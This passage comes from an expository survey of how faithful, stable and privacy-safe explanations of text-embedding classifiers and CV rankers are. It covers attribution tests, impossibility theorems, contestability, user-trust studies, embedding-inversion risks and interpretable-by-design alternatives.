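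Random deletions control for part of this problem because they also leave gaps, but losing a verb may disturb a sentence more than losing an adverb. Replacing "kill" with "beat" leaves no gap. In a CV ranking, deletion also shortens the text, which can itself change the cosine similarity, so the random deletions should remove as many words as the deletion being tested.

### Retraining and randomising

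Removing words from a text leaves gaps that the model did not see in training. A developer can avoid this problem by retraining. The developer removes the words that the explanation method ranked highest from every text, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random removals. If the first model is less accurate, the explanation method has found words that carry information about the label.

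But this tests a different model. Suppose the original filter relied on "kill" and the new one learns to use "tonight" and "regret" instead. Accuracy would hardly fall, even though the attribution was right. The test can compare methods across a dataset, but it can't show whether the explanation given to one poster was faithful.

To check whether an explanation depends on what the model learned, researchers can replace the learned weights with random numbers. If the method still highlights the same words, its highlights probably reflect something other than what the model learned. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the classifier on top of the encoder. They took the top quarter of tokens from each model and divided the number of tokens in both lists by the number in either. Two random lists would overlap by about 14% on this measure.

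| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68% | 69% |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

These are averages over four encoders and four datasets. Only SHAP's highlights changed much when an untrained classifier replaced the trained one. Some of the overlap for the gradient methods may come from the encoder, which was largely the same in both models. Even so, a platform could not use those highlights to show what its classifier had learned.

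Zafar and colleagues also found that attributions for untrained models usually beat random order in the deletion test, and they present this as a warning. A good deletion score is therefore no evidence that the model learned anything sensible. The result isn't a fault in the attribution methods, because an untrained network still computes something from its input words, and a faithful method should show what that is.

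An easier check is to request an explanation of the opposite label. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) found that some attention-based methods ranked the words almost identically whichever label they were explaining. A platform using such a method would highlight nearly the same words as evidence that a post was a threat and as evidence that it was harmless.

### Training the same model twice

The first column of the table shows stability. Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the encoder. The classifiers classified the tone of financial headlines, film-review sentences and whole film reviews, and predicted people's professions from their biographies. The two models in each pair gave the same label for 88% to 98% of texts, and the researchers compared attributions only for those texts.

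If each list has 20 tokens, lists with a 65% overlap share about 16 tokens and lists with a 56% overlap share about 14, so the overlaps are less alarming than they look. But these are averages, and some cases are worse. For a sentence praising "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", both models predicted a positive review, and plain gradients picked out six tokens for each model, of which only "at" and "yarn" were in both lists.

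Later work confirmed the problem with other models and methods. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a French encoder to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces. Models with similar accuracy gave different explanations. A simpler model built on textual features always gave the same explanation for a text, but was less accurate. The researchers conclude that one model's explanation isn't enough and that developers need to describe how explanations vary across equally good models.

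Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models per dataset and measured how well each explanation correlated with the average of the others. When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other "James", the explanations were almost perfectly stable. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. Stability varied even more between tasks. It was higher for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news from opinion, perhaps because the first pair differs more in vocabulary.

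The result for "John" matters to the applicant with the lighting networks, whose CV may have ranked low because it doesn't mention maintenance. An attribution can only highlight words that are in the CV, so if the system penalises an omission, the attribution has to credit other words, and which ones may depend on the training run. Adding a sentence about maintenance and rerunning the system avoids this problem.

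Some measurements exaggerate the instability. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) added random noise to the attention weights of a small encoder and found that token rankings from ten altered copies had a mean correlation of 0.637. In 88% of neighbouring token pairs, the order flipped in more than a tenth of comparisons. With real fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less, 14.5% of pairs flipped that often.

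Explanations can be faithful even if they differ between models, because two models can reach the same label in different ways. The employer should still explain the model that ranked the applicant, not an average of models it never used. But if retraining with another random seed changes the main reason, the employer shouldn't present that reason as a stable property of its system.

### Disagreement between methods

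Explanation methods also disagree about the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which reported the low correlations mentioned earlier, also found that practitioners had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Methods can agree more on the single most important word. In a test on emotion detection, *PLEX* (2025) and LIME named the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top three words overlapped by only about 50%. A platform therefore has less support for reporting the top three words than for reporting only the first.

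Two methods may give conflicting explanations because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, the same route from it, the same treatment of missing words and the same kind of altered text. Their protocol first checks that both methods explain the same output, since one might explain the probability and the other the score before conversion, and that both divide the text into the same units. If the methods still conflict after these checks, the developer has to return to the deletion tests to see which one predicts the filter's behaviour better.

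### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software can't remove every such failure. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete, meaning that their credits add up to the change in output from the baseline. Both are also linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method with both properties can guarantee a correct answer about how a model responds to changes in an input.

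Suppose two models each have one input, x, and both output 0.2 at the baseline, x = 0, and 0.9 at the actual value, x = 1. Completeness requires that x receive a credit of 0.7 in both. The first model's output rises steadily and keeps rising after x = 1. The second's reaches 1.0 at x = 0.8 and then falls, passing 0.9 at x = 1. Increasing x would help a person judged by the first model and hurt a person judged by the second, but both would receive the same explanation.

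The general theorem has two assumptions:

1. The input can vary around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
2. The type of model is flexible enough to include simple functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are.

For any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, such as rising and falling output, there are then two models, one with each behaviour, in which the input gets the same credit. So a rule that uses only the credit can't guarantee a better combination of true and false alarms than guessing. In particular, positive credit doesn't guarantee that more of the input would raise the output, and zero credit doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect.

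This is a worst-case result and might not hold for trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

None of these experiments used text. The theorem applies to integrated gradients, which vary the numbers in token vectors, but it does not directly cover words that are either present or absent. Shapley values can mislead for such words too. Suppose a filter outputs 0.4 when a post contains neither "kill" nor "you", 0.2 with "kill" alone, 0.7 with "you" alone and 0.9 with both. Adding "kill" first lowers the output by 0.2 and adding it second raises it by 0.2, so its Shapley value is 0. But deleting "kill" from the full post would lower the output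 from 0.9 to 0.7. SHAP's good results on film reviews show that it often finds words that matter, but the platform has to confirm each case.

The theorem leaves several options open. Gradients correctly describe small enough changes, and for a linear model all the usual methods give the right answer. Users can also query the model directly. If its output can't change faster than its input, then by the paper's formula five random queries have about a 92% chance of detecting an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change in one input. For ten inputs that vary together, a 90% chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 queries. Someone asking about one edit to a CV needs only one query, but searching through all possible edits is infeasible.

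Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the criticism to other methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models that could be in use to a less complex set. By this definition, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. All four become informative if the developer can vouch that the model is simple or that its output changes slowly as the input changes. Gradients also become informative if the explanation is known to hold throughout a region around the case.

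If a test shows that adding two years of repair work moves the CV from 60th to 15th, the applicant has learned a fact about the system, even without such assurances and even though it reveals little about other CVs. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for tested counterfactuals, when they conclude that one can't deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations without those assurances. The definition measures knowledge of the whole model, which an auditor needs and an applicant may not. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching to explanations a plain statement of what a reader may and may not conclude, derived from mathematical guarantees. For the CV, the statement could be that the employer tested only this edit.

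### Telling whether a decision was wrong

An applicant who appeals a decision has to show that it was wrong, and knowing how the model behaves may not be enough. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls a decision "epistemically correct" if it follows from applying the decision-maker's own threshold to the true probability of the outcome, given the person's features. The paper asks whether a reader can detect a violation of this standard by combining an explanation with a correct rule of thumb.

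They examine three kinds of conflict between an explanation and a rule. A counterfactual can conflict with the rule that very similar people should get the same decision. A LIME explanation can conflict with a rule about direction, for example that asking for a larger loan shouldn't improve the chance of approval. An anchor can conflict with a rule that certain facts are sufficient for approval. They prove that, under stated conditions, the first and third conflicts reveal a wrong decision somewhere near the person's case, while the second reveals only an inaccurate probability. In their view, none of these conflicts shows that the decision about the person was wrong.

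In one of their examples, a credit model rejects an applicant who asks for 1,344 but would have accepted a request for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, one decision is wrong, but it could be the acceptance. For example, suppose the true probability of repayment is x, the threshold is 0.5, and the model outputs 2x for values of x below 0.5. A person at 0.20 gets an output of 0.40 and is correctly rejected. A person at 0.26 gets an output of 0.52 and is wrongly accepted. The counterfactual describes the model accurately, and the two cases do deserve the same answer, but the correct answer for both is rejection.

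The argument about anchors has a gap, because the theorem concerns a person to whom the rule applies, but the person in the counterexample is at 0.55 and the rule covers only values below 0.5. If a correct rule did cover the person and the model decided otherwise, the decision would be wrong. The anchor still wouldn't help, because the rule and the decision already prove the error. This does suggest that an appeal depends on someone knowing the right answer from another source. For example, anyone who reads "I'll kill you at chess tonight" can see that it is harmless. Comparing it with the same message with "beat" then shows the platform what caused the mistake.

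Hiring fits the framework less well than lending because, as Robbins argues, no later event settles who the best candidate was. The rule that similar people should get similar decisions also fails when there are only 20 places, since two nearly identical CVs can fall on either side of the cut-off without any error.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision:

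1. Equally good models disagree. Suppose the employer trains 100 models by the same process, and 35 would shortlist the applicant. If the applicant belongs on the shortlist, 65% of the models are wrong, and if not, 35% are. A model picked at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of being wrong about this person. An employer that retrains its model to check stability can get this figure from the same runs.
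2. The system used wrong information. If it recorded two years of experience instead of twelve, the applicant should be able to have it rerun with the right figure.
3. The system left out relevant evidence, such as a reference confirming that the applicant repaired street lights.

The second of these relies on the same operation as a counterfactual text, changing the input and observing the output, except that the new version is true. The paper's conclusion is therefore less critical of explanation methods than its title suggests, because a company can use the same software to help people contest decisions if it lets them choose what to test. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a different standard, which requires only that people have enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. It also cites a warning that interpreting such explanations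 takes statistical and specialist knowledge that many people lack.

### Experiments with people

According to the overview in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), explanations affect people's judgements and behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the task, the kind of explanation and the study design.

One way to measure understanding is to ask people to predict what a model will do. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify artificial time series, where general knowledge was no help. The explanations resembled word attributions and were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%, and the comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. A small gain in a faithfulness score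 may therefore make no difference to readers.

Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so a satisfaction survey can't replace a test.

Catching errors is harder, because a persuasive explanation can support a wrong answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counted how often people switched when the AI's suggestion differed from their first choice.

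| Explanation and reader | Switched to a right suggestion | Switched to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Text explanations persuaded inexperienced readers almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Experienced readers were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones with text, but with bar charts they followed wrong suggestions slightly more often than right ones. The study reports these figures without a statistical test, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

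Accurate information can also mislead. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers, and that everyone else will pass. It is 93.7% accurate, while predicting that everyone will pass would be 94.8% accurate. They divided 83 people into three groups. The first saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and who had made the model. The second also saw accuracy statistics, and the third saw all of that plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

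People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also reported more trust than the group that saw least. Twelve of the 28 people in that group raised a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. No participant worked out the model's full rule.

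The study was small, and ratings of gender bias and overall bias did not differ significantly between the groups. It also included no measure of which features the model used, so it doesn't show that faithful attributions mislead people. It is still a reason to be wary of padding explanations. If an employer sent a rejected applicant a long, accurate report on the encoder's training data and test scores, the applicant might drop a justified complaint.

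Work cited in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) suggests that this happens because people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content. In that research, when the model was wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

Other results are more favourable. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who couldn't solve a problem themselves did much better with a language model's reasoning, or a summary of it, than with its answer alone. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checking factual claims rated written explanations more helpful than none. The explanations did not measurably increase reliance on wrong advice, and one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading them. The people checking claims could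 compare the explanation with evidence about the claim, while an applicant who receives only a score and a reason has much less to compare.

None of these experiments had people appeal against a decision about themselves. An employer could test whether its explanations help applicants appeal by planting errors, such as a CV cut off after the first page, and counting how many people find them with each kind of explanation.

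### Several methods as separate evidence

The best defence of imperfect explanations is that nobody has to rely on just one. A doctor may combine several fallible tests, and a developer can likewise combine attributions, training examples and altered texts. Suppose a method names "maintenance" as a reason 70% of the time when it is one and 30% of the time when it isn't. Starting from even odds, one positive result raises the probability to 70%. Three such results from methods whose errors are independent raise it to

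0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93.

If the three methods always make the same errors, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 70%. LIME and SHAP both delete words, so texts with missing words can mislead both in the same way. Gradients and integrated gradients both rely on the slope of the model's output, so they can share errors too. An attribution, a search for influential training examples and a realistic rewrite have less in common, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

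Each method must also do better than chance on the question at hand in tests on the same system and similar texts. Where the impossibility theorem applies in full, the 70% and 30% would both be 50%, and agreement among any number of methods would not help. The methods must also address the same claim, because "the word 'installation' lowered the score" and "the training data contain few installers" can both be true without supporting each other.

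The defence fails if the company chooses which results to report. With six methods and a CV of a thousand words, at least one method will probably give a harmless reason. The company should choose its methods before seeing the results and disclose any results that conflict.

For one applicant, agreement between methods is most useful for deciding which edit to try first. If all three methods point to maintenance, the company can add the applicant's real repair work to the CV and rerun the ranking with the other 199 CVs unchanged. In a separate run, it should instead add an equally long true sentence on another subject, to check that the extra length didn't cause the change.

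## Protecting personal data in embeddings and explanations

The employer has to keep the other 199 applicants' CVs, or at least their embeddings, to rerun the lighting CV against them. Software can extract personal data from embeddings even though people can't read them, so storing only the embeddings still carries a privacy risk. An explanation that makes the decision clearer can also disclose more of that data.

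### Reconstructing text from stored embeddings

According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), early attempts to reverse an embedding recovered only an unordered collection of words. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole sentences. Their system guesses the text, embeds the guess with the same encoder, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. It repeats this over many rounds. The system must be able to run the encoder but doesn't need access to its weights. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the same method to newer commercial encoders, using 800 texts of each kind.

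| Study and encoder | Texts | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, GTR-base | Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues, OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues, OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages | about 81 tokens | 8% |
| Elaasar and Lopes, GTR-base | Health-related prompts | 60–80 characters | 14.8% |
| Elaasar and Lopes, OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related prompts | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
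| Elaasar and Lopes, OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General prompts | 60–80 characters | 24.5% |

The lower figures from 2026 don't show that newer encoders are safer, because the tests used different settings. The 92% figure was reached with up to 50 rounds of correction and several candidate texts, and it fell to 40.6% with only one candidate. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds and one candidate. With those settings for both encoders, the system recovered three times as many health prompts from the newer OpenAI encoder's embeddings as from GTR-base's. The prompts were questions about health, not patient records, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made them easy to guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how many prompts the system would have guessed without the embeddings.

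Longer texts are harder to recover word for word, but the 81-token reconstructions still scored 84 out of 100 for overlap with the original words. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens, about a tenth of an average CV, so their results don't show that anyone could recover a full CV from one embedding. A company that splits each CV into short passages and embeds them separately makes the text easier to recover.

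An attacker may be able to learn personal details without recovering the exact wording. Morris and colleagues also tested clinical notes, cut to 32 tokens, with invented names replacing the patients' real ones. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names. They conclude that embeddings need the same protection as the text. An employer that deletes a rejected applicant's CV but keeps the embedding may still hold much of the CV's content.

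Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, from 2025, which uses a small number of leaked embeddings to learn a linear map from the company's embedding space to the attacker's. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs no leaked examples or training, only the ability to query the encoder. All the attacks the paper compares require either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Encoder access is easy to get when the company rents a public encoder. By the rotation argument, the company could rotate all its embeddings with a secret matrix without changing any rankings, but a rotation is a linear map, so an attacker with enough leaked pairs of texts and embeddings could probably recover it.

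### Traits that nobody entered

An embedding can also reveal information that is not stated in its source data. *Social Knowledge for Cross-Domain User Preference Modeling* (Lotan, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) represents each Twitter user by the average embedding of the popular accounts they follow. Accounts with the same followers have similar embeddings. Classifiers from earlier work then infer the user's gender, age, ethnicity, education and politics from that average. For example, they labelled almost 90% of the sampled followers of Bernie Sanders, Chuck Schumer and Nancy Pelosi as Democrats. The paper gives no accuracy figures for these classifiers.

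Its ethics statement nevertheless calls the embeddings "effectively anonymized" and says that nobody can recover users' identities from them. The study didn't test this claim. Even if the claim is true, a platform that stores each vector beside an account name can still tell whose politics it is inferring.

CVs can also reveal gender after obvious clues are removed. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, started with 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms. They matched men and women with similar experience, education and skills, which left 348,000 CVs, and removed names, email addresses, web links, hobbies and gendered words such as "waitress". Given one man's CV and one woman's, a neural classifier trained on the remaining text would tell which was which 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

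That classifier took the text itself as input. Another, given only an average of older word embeddings, scored 0.68, and a published method for removing gender from such embeddings lowered the score only to 0.67. Current encoders probably retain more information than an average of word vectors does, so an employer should train a probe to predict gender from its own embeddings. Even if the probe succeeds, that wouldn't show that the ranking uses gender.

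AI writing tools can add clues to an applicant's gender that remain after the name is removed. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), Leininger, Veit and colleagues had language models write German CVs from 30 real job-matching profiles, varying only the applicant's name. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A word-count classifier still identified the gender of the deleted name 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Both models tended to use the neutral word *Fachkraft* ("specialist") for women. The classifier's accuracy for ethnicity was close to chance. The study began as a student consulting project and used few profiles, but it suggests that leaving one's name out of the prompt is a simple precaution.

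### Showing people the training examples

If a platform explains a post's removal by showing the training examples that most influenced the decision, it exposes what other people wrote. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested how much of a training set someone could collect by repeatedly requesting such explanations. For data with many features, they reconstructed almost the entire training set.

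Under a linear classifier, a training post contributes αₖ (cₖ · c) to the decision. If all embeddings have length 1, the dot product reaches its maximum of 1 when the new post is the training post itself. This may be why Shokri and colleagues found that training examples were frequently returned as their own explanations. Someone who submits a post and gets it back as an explanation has learned that it was in the training data.

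Posts that the classifier fits badly have a larger αₖ and are more exposed. If it gives a typical labelled threat a probability of 0.95 and an unusual one 0.40, their weights are proportional to the shortfalls from 1, which are 0.05 and 0.60. At equal similarity, the unusual post therefore counts twelve times as much and will appear in many more explanations. Shokri and colleagues, who used influence functions, likewise found that a few unusual or mislabelled records had a strong influence almost everywhere, and that minorities' data were at high risk of exposure.

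### What attributions disclose

An attribution can reveal who was in the training data, even though it covers only the words of the person's own text. If a hospital trained its classifier on patients with one disease, for example, knowing that someone was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

Shokri and colleagues tested whether a simulated attacker could tell which records a model was trained on. The attacker saw the model's output and attribution for each record. Half the records came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The most useful clue was how much the numbers within an attribution varied. Training pushes the boundary between labels away from the training examples, so a new record is more likely to lie near it, where the model is unsure and the attribution varies more. Gradients leaked a significant amount, and integrated gradients somewhat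 less. Methods that alter the input many times leaked less still, but Shokri and colleagues explained this by the unrealistic inputs these methods create, which can also make the explanations less faithful.

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers with an attacker who saw only the attributions. They measured the percentage of training images the attacker identified while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand images not used in training. Guessing would identify 0.1% of the training images. The table gives the percentages identified for one of their three image collections.

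| Method | Standard attack | Stronger attack | Stronger attack, safer settings | Stronger attack, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 4.88 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 5.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 10.26 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Anchors | not tested | 45.44 | 14.16 | 41.79 |

The second column may overstate the leakage. For the stronger attack, Ben Hmida and colleagues trained the attacker with outside images from a different source than the training images, so it may partly have learned to tell two kinds of picture apart. With images from the same source, it did little better than guessing. LIME also leaked more than integrated gradients here, which conflicts with the earlier findings. An employer therefore can't pick a method from a published ranking and assume it is private.

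*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that inferred people's gender and race from attributions and another that reconstructed inputs from Shapley values. Neither study used text. The paper notes that research on such leaks has mostly covered tables and images, so the risk from attributions for CVs is unknown. Applicants already know what their own CVs say, so these leaks matter most when the employer passes the explanation to somebody else.

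A readable model may protect personal data less well than an opaque one. In one study cited by the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), attackers identified training records more successfully from decision trees, and from simple models built to imitate an opaque one, than from the opaque models.

### Choosing what each reader sees

The applicant with the lighting networks doesn't need to see anyone else's record. Showing how a change to the applicant's own CV affects the score is more useful than a list of past applicants, and it reveals only how the system scores two versions of one text. Ben Hmida and colleagues cite an attack that used counterfactuals to identify training records, so this approach still carries some risk. If training examples are withheld, the applicant can't see whether bad data caused the result, but a data protection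 authority or a court can examine them under the procedure the Court of Justice set out for trade secrets and other people's data.

Averages can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose the employer tells applicants how well the 20 shortlisted candidates matched "maintenance" on average. One candidate drops out, another replaces them, and the average rises from 0.25 to 0.26. Anyone who saw both figures can work out that the newcomer scored 20 × 0.01 = 0.20 more than the person who left. Publishing the average once, after the shortlist is final, avoids this.

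Developers need the influential examples to repair a system, and auditors may need all the stored embeddings. Both should follow the same access rules that apply to the original texts. Removing names from the file before sending it to an auditor doesn't make the embeddings anonymous if the encoder's input included those names.

### Removing identifiers

Deleting names and addresses before embedding the CV is safer, because an attacker cannot extract a name that the encoder never received, but might guess one from other details. Deleting the name also stops it from affecting the ranking.

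Removing subtler signals reduces predictive accuracy more. Parasurama and Sedoc deleted more and more of the words that best predicted gender, and measured how well one model still identified gender and how well another predicted which applicants the firms had called back. Deleting 10,000 words lowered the gender score from 0.82 to 0.72, and deleting 40,000 lowered it to 0.54, close to chance. The callback predictions stayed about as accurate until the gender score fell to about 0.7, then got worse. Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain the gender classifier after each deletion, so a retrained one could probably identify gender better than these scores suggest.

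After any deletion, the employer has to show the applicant the shortened text. It still needs to store applicants' gender separately so it can compare selection rates.

### Adding noise

A company can blur the stored embeddings by adding a random number to every coordinate:

c̃ = c + λε,

where each entry of ε comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Morris and colleagues tried this with GTR-base on 32-token texts. At λ = 0.01, the average search score fell by only 2%, from 0.302 to 0.296, while a measure of matching phrases in the reconstructions dropped to 13% of its original value. At λ = 0.1, search stopped working. They hadn't trained their system on noisy embeddings, so a better-prepared attacker might do better, and even a failed reconstruction could leave enough to infer what a patient was being treated for.

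An average loss of 2% can still matter to an individual applicant. If the advert's embedding has length 1 and no noise, the noise in a CV's dot product with it has a standard deviation of λ. For the difference between two CVs, the standard deviation is √2 × λ, or 0.014 when λ is 0.01. Two candidates whose true scores are 0.60 and 0.61 would swap places about 24% of the time. An employer that adds noise has to tell applicants near the cut-off that chance affected their ranking. It should also draw the noise once and store the result, because anyone who obtained many copies with different noise could average it out.

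Another protection is to add noise to the explanation itself. Ben Hmida and colleagues limited extreme values in gradient attributions, set weak ones to zero and added noise. For methods with adjustable settings, such as SHAP and LIME, they searched for safer settings, for instance dividing the image into fewer, larger pieces. For a CV, this would mean crediting paragraphs instead of words, which tells the applicant less. Across all methods and image collections, they report cutting leaks by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of at most 3.3% in the usefulness of the explanations. But they measured usefulness as stability under small changes to the input, and even a blank explanation would be stable, so it remains open whether the altered explanations were still faithful. The alternative in the last column of the table, adding noise while training the model, reduced the model's own performance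 by 2.5% to 10% and hardly helped with anchors.

Dhaini and colleagues did measure faithfulness, and on text. They rewrote film reviews, news articles and customer reviews with three methods based on differential privacy, trained five encoders on the results, and tested four attribution methods by deleting words. Differential privacy limits how much an output can reveal about its source. For any two texts x and x′ and any rewritten text y,

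P(y given x) / P(y given x′) ≤ e^ε,

so a smaller ε means stricter protection. They combined accuracy and faithfulness into one score from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the strictest setting of one method, DP-BART, lowered the score for news articles from 0.77 to 0.31, while its mildest setting gave 0.76. Some mild settings even scored higher than the original texts, though results for the originals varied so much between encoders that this may be chance.

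The study didn't measure how much private information the rewritten texts still revealed, and the formal privacy guarantee was weak. At ε = 1, no rewritten text is more than 2.7 times as likely to come from one source as from another. At DP-BART's strictest setting, ε = 500, that limit is a number with more than 200 digits. The noise may still hinder a real attacker, but the company couldn't cite the guarantee as proof that it does.

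### Limiting repeated queries

Reconstructing text from its embedding depends heavily on repeated use of the encoder. In one comparison by Morris and colleagues, a system that could embed its guesses recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for a system that couldn't. An employer with a private encoder can therefore make reconstruction much harder by restricting who may run it and how often. These restrictions don't help if the encoder is public, because the attacker can query it elsewhere.

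Limiting how many times someone can request influential training examples prevents them from collecting the whole training set, though even one request may expose a stranger's record. The limit also hinders applicants with honest questions, who may need ten submissions to find out whether the score is stable and several more to test different edits. The employer can run the repeat test itself and report the result, let each applicant try a small number of truthful changes to their own CV, and give an auditor a separate account without the limit.

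## Building embeddings from readable features

All the methods described so far are attempts to explain an existing embedding. An employer could instead describe each CV by readable features, meaning inputs that a person can understand and check, and rank applicants on those.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The best-known argument for this approach is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by design. Rudin mostly uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the original. The simpler model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the original, it could replace it. If it is right for 90% of people, the other 10% get a false explanation, and nobody knows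 which people are affected.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in this data, so a model that imitates COMPAS can reproduce its scores while using features that COMPAS ignores.

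Rudin also calls it a myth that accurate models must be opaque. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but an algorithm trained on data from Broward County, Florida, found three rules that predict about as well. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

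Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to imitations of the ranker, not to tested edits, which show what the ranker itself did. Rudin also objects to counterfactuals, partly because the smallest change can differ from person to person. The claim about accuracy is strongest for data with "a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features". A CV is text that someone must first turn into such features, and that step may reduce accuracy.

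### Two replies to Rudin

One practical objection is that companies usually lack the expertise to build their own interpretable models, so they buy general-purpose ones and think about explanation later (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*). Post-hoc methods work with the systems already in use. They can also explain past decisions, which Madsen and colleagues, in their earlier survey, consider valuable in legal proceedings. A rejected applicant needs an explanation of the ranker that rejected them, which a better model built later can't provide.

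A convenient explanation isn't necessarily faithful, though. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on approximations as a limitation that post-hoc methods share.

The other reply, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone proves it, so models described as inherently interpretable must pass the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc explanations. The 2024 paper gives the example of partly readable networks that answer a question by writing a small program, such as "find, then filter, then take the largest number". Anyone can read the program, but each step is an opaque network that may not do what its name suggests.

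### Answers as dimensions

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, built an embedding called QA-Emb from a language model's answers to yes/no questions. For a text x and d questions,

v(x) = (a₁, a₂, …, a_d), where aᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

Training such an embedding means choosing questions instead of adjusting weights. Benara and colleagues wanted to predict brain activity in three people who listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. They proceeded as follows:

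1. They gave GPT-4 six prompts about the task, which produced 674 questions.
2. Two smaller language models answered every question for each stretch of ten words.
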